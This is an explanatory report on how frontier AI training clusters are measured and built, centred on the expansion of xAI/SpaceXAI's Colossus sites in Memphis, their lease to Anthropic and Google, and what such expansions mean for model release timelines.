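# How planned expansions of AI training clusters affect rival developers' timelines

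## What is a frontier training cluster, and how is its size measured?

A frontier training cluster is a very large group of AI chips, linked so that they can share one calculation. Companies use these clusters to build models at or near the highest current capability. Only a few companies work at that level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was called xAI until SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. More compute (computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it) has tended to give better models, and these companies publicise their building plans early and in round numbers. In December 2024, xAI's plan to expand Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, from 100,000 chips to at least one million became public.

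An announced cluster expansion could lead to a better model soon, push rivals to build faster, or come to very little. Working out which starts with checking what the quoted figure measures. Companies describe a site's size in chips, gigawatts or dollars, and a site that looks enormous by one measure can look average by another.

### Chips, racks and cooling

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one chip working at full capacity uses roughly 1,000 watts, similar to a microwave oven. Most public estimates of cluster size come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

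Training one model on many thousands of chips means splitting the calculation among them, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so builders pack them close together and join them with very fast network links. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 kilowatts common for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then expel the heat. These outdoor units are hard to hide, so satellite photographs can help outsiders check a company's claims.

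Epoch AI counts a group of AI buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart, even if no network connects them. The largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, because its owner may split it among several jobs. A developer can also link several campuses into one cluster, though few do so yet.

### Three uses for the same chips

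Developers must divide this hardware among experiments, training runs and inference. Experiments test new training methods, mostly at small scale. A training run is the long computation that produces a particular model. Inference means running the finished model, mainly to serve customers. Developers cannot simply skip the experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that a company wants to be sure of its method before using it in a large, long training run.

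Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development (experiments and training together) and inference. The research share had been higher the year before. A company's total chip count therefore doesn't show how many chips it will use to develop its next model.

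### Chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts, dollars

Chip count is the simplest measure of a cluster's size but also the easiest to misread, because chips differ enormously in speed and even the word "chip" can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 server contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates, an industry claim of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, so a reader who counted them as superchips would double the GPU count.

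Clusters that use different chips can be compared by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips at a site in 8-bit arithmetic (numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that lets chips run faster) and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the peak for one H100. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that most training does not use.

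A million new chips therefore don't necessarily provide the same computing power as a million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. At that rate, 400,000 chips would be enough to meet a promise of a million H100-equivalents, and a million chips would provide 2.5 million. Older chips can count for less than one H100 each. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, which would equal only about 7,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

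The size of a planned cluster also depends on when it is built. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year. So if a company promises a million chips and uses the current hardware when it builds the cluster, a later date means more computing power. A million H100-equivalents is a fixed amount of computing power, which takes fewer chips to reach as chips improve.

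Even H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. Inference also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Power is the measure of a cluster's size that outsiders can check best. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, while total facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI converts IT power to total facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. A site with one gigawatt of IT power therefore has 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of total facility power, and a company can truthfully announce either the IT or the total figure. The chips account for only part of the IT power. In servers like Nvidia's, a 1,000-watt chip needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power once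 processors, memory, networking and other components are included, or about 2.4 kilowatts of total facility power at a site with the higher overhead. These figures are all capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

The assumed cost in the same methodology is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The table applies that rate to the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's data as of late November 2026. The owners and users listed come from Epoch AI's record of the largest sites.

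| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kW | Cost at $38bn per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 | $47bn |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 | $39bn |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 | $31bn |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 | $26bn |
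| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 | $24bn |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because its chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt. The cost model uses only power, so the dollar column ranks the sites in the same order as their megawatts and adds no new information.

Rankings also change quickly. At the start of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. By planned final size, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is not in the table, ranked first with 2,263 megawatts planned for 2028, and Colossus 2 ranked fifth.

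None of these figures is precise. Where companies disclose nothing, Epoch AI estimates power by counting cooling units and their fans in satellite images. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The gap between New Carlisle and Abilene is small enough that it could be due to estimation error.

### From a cluster to a training run

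Developers and regulators describe a training run by its total FLOP, which is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver after all the waiting and the breakdowns. Take 100,000 H100s at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each (their speed in 16-bit arithmetic), 35 per cent utilisation and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

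100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilisation of 35 per cent is realistic, judging by the published numbers for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that the training run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the run's length as 90 to 100 days. In that time, the 25,000 A100s, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, could have done about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 34 per cent. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent.

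The run in the example would use about fourteen times as much compute as GPT-4's training, which the same cluster could repeat in a week. It would still be smaller than the largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100,000 H100s would need about 165 days to match that, or less if they switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles their speed and which most frontier runs now seem to use. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a later model has very probably passed it without anyone publishing a figure.

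A developer can do a bigger training run without a bigger cluster, by training for longer or devoting more of its existing hardware to a single job. Developers have had plenty of spare capacity for this. Pilz and colleagues calculate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that came before those runs.

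### What the FLOP buy

The case for building such large clusters rests on scaling laws. These are observed patterns in which a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers train it with more compute and increase its size and the amount of training data to match. Developers can extrapolate the curve, but it flattens. If ten times the compute removes a tenth of the avoidable error, removing a tenth of what remains takes another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original compute. Scaling laws also don't show how much more useful the model becomes at tasks such as writing software.

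Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. If today's methods reach a given error with a third of the FLOP that the base year's methods needed, the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 9 × 10²⁶ of effective compute. A rival with a third of the hardware and methods three times as efficient would have the same effective compute. Developers find such methods largely through experiments, which is one reason they don't use all their chips for the next big training run.

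### Who owns a cluster and who uses it

Often one company builds a cluster and another trains on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave. When Amazon enlarges New Carlisle, it mainly affects Anthropic's timeline. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with vast numbers of chips, but they share those chips with cloud customers and the parents' other products, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

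Its central estimates for the same date are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.2 million for Anthropic and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI now has the largest single site in the world, but it probably used the least compute of the five leading developers on that date, and it has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. The size of a developer's largest site can overstate or understate how much compute it uses.

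OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Measured in H100-equivalents, its capacity grew about seventeenfold over the same two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### How fast clusters grow

Pilz and colleagues assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed equally, each adding 1.6-fold growth a year. Power needs doubled annually, and hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year.

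At the start of the period, the leading system was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that had 27,648 chips, needed 13 megawatts of power and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts and used $7 billion of hardware. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in such systems, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

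More recent rates are higher. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Cost has probably risen about as fast as power, since the price of AI hardware per watt has hardly changed.

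It is less certain that growth has sped up. The 3.3 figure comes from ten data points, and when Epoch AI randomly perturbed them to mimic measurement error, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, which includes the older estimate of 2.5. The two studies also use different measures. One covers the top ten systems in 16-bit arithmetic, and the other covers a single record-holder in 8-bit. World supply shows no sign of a surge, with the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

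At 3.3-fold growth a year, the record for a single site increases tenfold in a little under two years. At the older rate of 2.5-fold, the same increase takes two and a half years. A developer that starts at the record, announces a tenfold expansion and finishes it in two years therefore stays at the front but gains almost nothing on the trend.

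## What became of the plan to expand Colossus tenfold?

The first Colossus data centre occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, construction started in late April 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s running by 2 September. On its promotional web page *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says this took 122 days and that others had told it to expect 24 months.

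xAI also claims to have doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in a further 92 days, but that count leaves some time out. The company's own timeline has 276 days between breaking ground and reaching 200,000 chips in February 2025, and 122 plus 92 is only 214. By Epoch AI's dates, the second 100,000 chips came five and a half months after the first. That is still very fast, and Colossus remained the largest single site in the world until June 2025.

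The 200,000 chips were 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That brought the building's total to about 230,000 chips, or 276,000 H100-equivalents, and it has not grown since.

xAI saved time by reusing an old factory and by generating electricity on site while it waited for the grid. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found that the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025, little more than half of what the computing hardware alone needed by then. Gas turbines made up the difference. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them at the peak, though the original permit covered 15. Once the grid supply had grown to 300 megawatts, xAI removed most of the turbines.

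### A million chips, with no date

In early December 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business association, announced that xAI would expand Colossus to house at least one million GPUs. It also said that Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro would set up operations in Memphis, Dang reported in *Musk's xAI plans massive expansion of AI supercomputer in Memphis*. Dang's report doesn't mention a completion date, cost or type of chip.

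xAI took up the number in its own publicity. Its web page advertises a "roadmap to 1M GPUs", again without a date, next to the claim that nobody else has come close to building at such size and speed. A deadline does appear in a later report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *马斯克放下豪言：SpaceX数据中心项目GPU数量到年底将翻一倍* (2026), which recalls that xAI had planned to have a million Nvidia GPUs in Memphis by 2026.

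### Colossus 2 and its turbines

Most of the new chips went to a second site. On 7 March 2025 xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse elsewhere in Memphis and 100 acres next to it. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) reported in *xAI's Colossus 2* that by 22 August there were 119 chillers outside, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of hardware, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. They calculated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. The cooling was ready before the first working cluster there, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates to about October 2025.

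The new site had no turbines or substation. xAI had bought a disused Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Power lines carry the electricity to Memphis, and Tesla batteries help manage the supply. Many of the turbines belong to Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a rental company. In September 2025, Solaris had about 400 megawatts serving xAI and expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts in operation by the second quarter of 2027.

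The US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has warned investors that an injunction or a revoked permit could harm its AI business.

SpaceX described the growth of Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of compute power. The second had 110,000 GB300s, the successor chip, and 220 megawatts. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. These figures appear to count single GPUs rather than superchips, because 210 megawatts divided by 110,000 is 1.9 kilowatts, about what one GPU and its share of a server would draw.

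Musk publicly claimed more capacity than xAI had built. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's finding that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's record for that month lists only the first cluster as running, with 239 megawatts of IT power. The site came close to a gigawatt of IT power in June.

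The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites. The last row uses Epoch's late-November figure for Colossus 2 and rests on the assumption that Colossus 1 has not changed since June.

| Date | Colossus 1 (H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | Both sites | IT power, both sites (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | – | 100,000 | 139 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | – | 200,000 | 278 |
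| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | – | 276,000 | 340 |
| 19 October 2025 | 209,000 | 278,000 | 487,000 | 507 |
| 6 April 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | 832,000 | 830 |
| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 | 1,286 |
| Late November 2026 | 276,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,751,000 | 1,586 |

### When did the total reach one million?

The two sites together passed one million H100-equivalents between April and June 2026, about a year and a half after the chamber's announcement. Colossus 2 alone had passed that number by mid-June.

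Counting actual chips rather than H100 equivalents gives a later date for the tenfold expansion, because each GB200 or GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. 财联社 reported that Musk posted an inventory on X on 24 September 2026, listing 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, or 550,000 chips in total. He expected 220,000 more GB300s to start running the following week, 220,000 in November and, with luck, another 220,000 in late December. He said the chips come in multiples of 110,000 mainly because the central switches can take only a limited number of fibre-optic cables.

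Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the resulting total near 1.44 million chips. That must include the 230,000 at Colossus 1, since Colossus 2 would have only 1.21 million after all three deliveries. On Musk's schedule, the two sites together reached one million chips in early October 2026, 22 months after the announcement. Colossus 2 would have 990,000 after the November delivery, so no single site would hold a million until the December delivery.

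Outside estimates don't confirm this schedule. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Epoch AI's late-November figure for Colossus 2 equals about 580,000 chips, or 810,000 with Colossus 1. Its margin of error, a factor of 1.4, could cover the October delivery but not the November one as well. The estimate could also be missing new buildings. Musk has announced two more data centres for Colossus 2, Gun Range and Spam, due by the end of the year. Both are in Southaven, Mississippi, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

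Chips can also be installed without running. Morales reported that SpaceXAI was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, which suggests that the existing power supply would not have been enough. In autumn 2025, xAI removed some chillers at Colossus 1 while it changed the cooling system, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of working capacity from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 until November, although the chips presumably stayed in place.

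Colossus probably reached, or will reach, a million working chips in the last three months of 2026. The only evidence for a more exact date is Musk's own schedule. By then, xAI's successor was no longer the only company using the chips.

### The lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the time, Colossus 1 provided about a third of the computing power at the two sites.

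SpaceX's S-1 made the price public two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. The S-1 also showed that the deal had grown to include part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs. If that meant all of Colossus 1 and 95,000 of the newer chips, Anthropic was renting nearly half of the chips that Epoch AI counted at the two sites that month, and about 37 per cent of the computing power.

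After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the terms had since changed. According to its S-1 of 26 October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The monthly payment would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, and the notice period was still 90 days.

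Anthropic is now SpaceX's largest customer, having overtaken the US government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). SpaceX reported that 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Those payments came to about $5 billion, roughly two-thirds of the $7.6 billion that SpaceX's whole AI business, including Grok and the computing leases, took in that quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

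### Why lease to a rival?

xAI spent two years presenting Colossus 1 as proof of its lead, then rented all of it to Anthropic, a competitor that was short of compute. The simplest explanation is that xAI had more chips than it could use. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook says that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios also cites a report in The Information that xAI was using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential.

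The 11 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a lack of customers than it looks. If it measures utilisation of peak speed, even a well-run training job would reach only about 35 per cent, and every chip could have been busy. The low figure would then suggest inefficient software more than weak demand. Axios acknowledges that the cause is unclear.

A second, technical explanation is that Colossus 1 contains three types of chip, and in a large training run the faster ones would have to wait for the slower ones. This matters less for inference, where different groups of chips can handle different customers' requests independently. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use the Colossus chips for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). But 200,000 of the 230,000 chips have the same arithmetic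 speed, and xAI could have trained on those and used the B200s for something else. The mixture might have made Colossus 1 the less attractive of the two sites for training, but it doesn't explain why xAI could spare the whole building.

The timing of the lease suggests a financial motive. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and the lease gave it a large paying customer to show investors. According to Axios, the lease also let Musk avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips. The share sale would explain a deal in May, but not the amendments that more than doubled the monthly payment by October, when the sale was over.

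SpaceX says it kept its options open. Musk wrote on 28 May that the short contract term "was our request, not Anthropic's". On 1 June the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that if the agreements ended it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, because it would have had to file in full any contract on which its business substantially depended. It later accepted longer fixed periods, which suggests that it had become less concerned about getting the chips back quickly.

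The best explanation is that the lease began because of spare capacity and grew because of the price, though some accounts overstate the profit. Epoch AI puts the full capital cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $18.6 billion, nearly 15 months of Anthropic's payments at the original rate. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month. That estimate uses a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the two clusters, taken from a draft of the S-1. For 430 megawatts, the total is about $1.2 billion, just under one monthly payment, but this is far too little to include the chips.

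### Google and Cursor

Google also rents chips from SpaceX, although it designs its own. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to June 2029, it pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $8,400 per chip. Colossus 2 grows in blocks of that many GPUs. Anthropic's original rate was about $3,800 per chip per month, but most of its chips were older.

We can use these prices to guess how many more chips Anthropic is getting for its larger payment. If it pays Google's rate, the increase from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month would buy about 220,000, or two more blocks. Anthropic would then have about 545,000 chips. With Google's 110,000, the two companies would have 45 per cent of the 1.44 million chips planned for the end of the year.

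The third user, Cursor, makes AI coding software. It began as an outside partner with access to Colossus, but SpaceX has since acquired it, so its use of the chips now counts as SpaceX's own. It still competes with Grok's training for capacity.

### Grok's release dates

xAI trained two major models on Colossus 1. Musk said in July 2024 that Grok 3, which was to use the first 100,000 H100s, would come out at the end of that year. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, about seven weeks late. Musk then promised a version 3.5 for May 2025, which xAI skipped. Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025. For that model xAI used the 200,000-chip cluster to run an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a reward for good answers.

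Colossus 2 was supposed to produce Grok 5. Musk first said the model would appear by the end of 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026, but it missed both dates. In its S-1, quoted by Willison (2026) on 20 May, SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". By then the first cluster there had been running for about seven months, and the latest release was Grok 4.3, from April.

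In a September 2026 post, made the same day as his chip inventory, Musk predicted that SpaceX's AI effort would take the lead in about six months, around March 2027, if it kept up its rate of progress. He noted that the effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI.

### The newer targets

Musk has replaced the million-chip goal with larger ones. In July 2025 he wrote on X that xAI aimed to have 50 million H100-equivalents online within five years. The two Memphis sites had about 1.75 million in late November 2026, or 3.5 per cent of that target. To reach 50 million by July 2030, they would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year, roughly as fast as the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing.

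The second target is much closer. In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that the company was aiming for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* puts the rated power of its data centres at the time at 1.4 gigawatts, which makes the planned increase sevenfold, though Musk said "about 10 times more". Darth Sahara (2026) reported a different version in *Илон Маск заявил о росте вычислительных мощностей SpaceX*, with more than 10 gigawatts, 2 million Nvidia GPUs and a growth factor of just over five. Two million chips sharing 10 gigawatts would have 5 kilowatts each, more than twice what Colossus 2 needs per chip today. The expansion would include Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which could explain some of the difference.

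Musk expects the 10 gigawatts to earn $300 billion to $500 billion a year, or $30 to $50 per watt. Google's contract already falls within that range, at about $11 billion a year for a block that needs some 250 megawatts, or $44 per watt. His forecast depends on customers paying similar prices for several times as much capacity.

The recent pace of building doesn't suggest that SpaceX will reach its 10-gigawatt target, although Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reported in November that analysts considered the target realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites added about 300 megawatts of IT power between mid-June and late November, or less than 60 a month. If the target refers to IT power, SpaceX needs another 8.4 gigawatts in 13 months, or about 650 megawatts a month. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the full addition would cost around $320 billion, more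 than five times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

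## When does an announced cluster arrive, and when does it yield a model?

A company that announces a gigawatt cluster still has to build it, which has typically taken two to two and a half years from the start of land clearing. After that, getting from working chips to a released model has taken anywhere from five months to most of a year. The 122 days that xAI needed for its first 100,000 chips are a poor guide to other companies' schedules, and to those of its own larger sites.

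### From bare land to working chips

Power is often the slowest part. A gigawatt site needs as much electricity as a city, and developers face long queues for a grid connection. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has seven sites in the United States. At least three of them will burn gas on site to avoid the queue, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). On-site generation also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows two to three years for a very large power plant, the optimistic end of a historical range of two to six years.

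Epoch AI tracks construction by dating three milestones at each site: the start of land clearing, the first sign of working chips, and when total facility power reaches one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts the median time from land clearing to one gigawatt at two to two and a half years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

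Two sites that OpenAI uses, or probably uses, show how much construction time depends on the builder. At Abilene in Texas, the first building was running 16 months after land clearing began, and the eighth probably started running after 29 months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building took 33 months, based on dates in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

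Epoch AI assumes that after a building has a roof, it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It can take longer. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by late September 2025 and probably didn't start running until May 2026. The chips go in fairly quickly. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to fill the first building with 50,000 GB200s.

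Then the builder has to switch the power on. Meta put some of the chips at Prometheus, its site in New Albany, Ohio, in weatherproof tents to save time. Twelve tents at the northern end looked complete in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, but none had a working power plant. Epoch AI expected six to start by the end of November, but the other six not until July 2028, when the next gas plant should be ready. Meta may therefore have saved very little time by using tents there.

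### From working chips to a released model

Once the chips are running, researchers test training methods at increasing scale before they commit to a training run. GPT-4's run lasted 90 to 100 days. The developer then refines the raw model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, a stage called post-training. Testers also look for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. OpenAI finished GPT-4's training run in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, so the work after the run took about twice as long as the run.

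xAI has been faster. It released Grok 3 five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips at Colossus started up, and Grok 4 less than five months after it doubled the cluster. Grok 5 has taken longer. These intervals understate the work involved, because a developer can run experiments on older chips while builders finish the new site. A company can also save time by cutting its safety tests short.

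Developers don't put a whole new cluster straight into one giant run, partly because they need to test methods first. Another reason is that the cluster arrives one building at a time, and researchers have other uses for each building as it opens, such as generating synthetic training data, comparing ideas and training models that the company never releases.

Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that (9.6 per cent) went into the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5.

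Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated how many FLOP each company's released models had required, converted these into chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. By their estimate, final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

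MiniMax's higher share could mean that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for the leaders, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

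All three percentages measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, a tenth of a year's R&D compute equals only about 36 days on all of a developer's research chips. Multiplying a new cluster's size by a year of running time will therefore greatly overestimate the next model's training compute.

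### How Epoch AI tracks the sites

Companies seldom say when a building starts operating, so most of these dates come from Epoch AI's tracking. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and permit databases. They date land clearing with free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which are coarse but frequent. They then buy sharper commercial images to count the cooling units outside each building and the fans on each unit.

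Since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, cooling capacity gives a good estimate of power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number and size of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

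Permits provide a separate check on a site's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a builder usually needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists their number and size. Builders often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, though less often at the largest sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

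Epoch AI converts a site's power into computing capacity by assuming that the site contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier, unless the owner has disclosed the type. Its estimates of IT power have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its starting dates to be right to within three months for sites that have held the size record, and to within six months for other sites.

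The method is more reliable for telling whether a building is finished than whether the equipment inside is running. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as running because they looked finished. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle then implied that only two were running, and Epoch AI halved its estimate of current capacity. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents as of late May, and it has since cut that estimate to 419,000. Infrared drone video from August helped to settle how much of the site was running, because it showed heat at the roof vents of four tents but not at those of two others.

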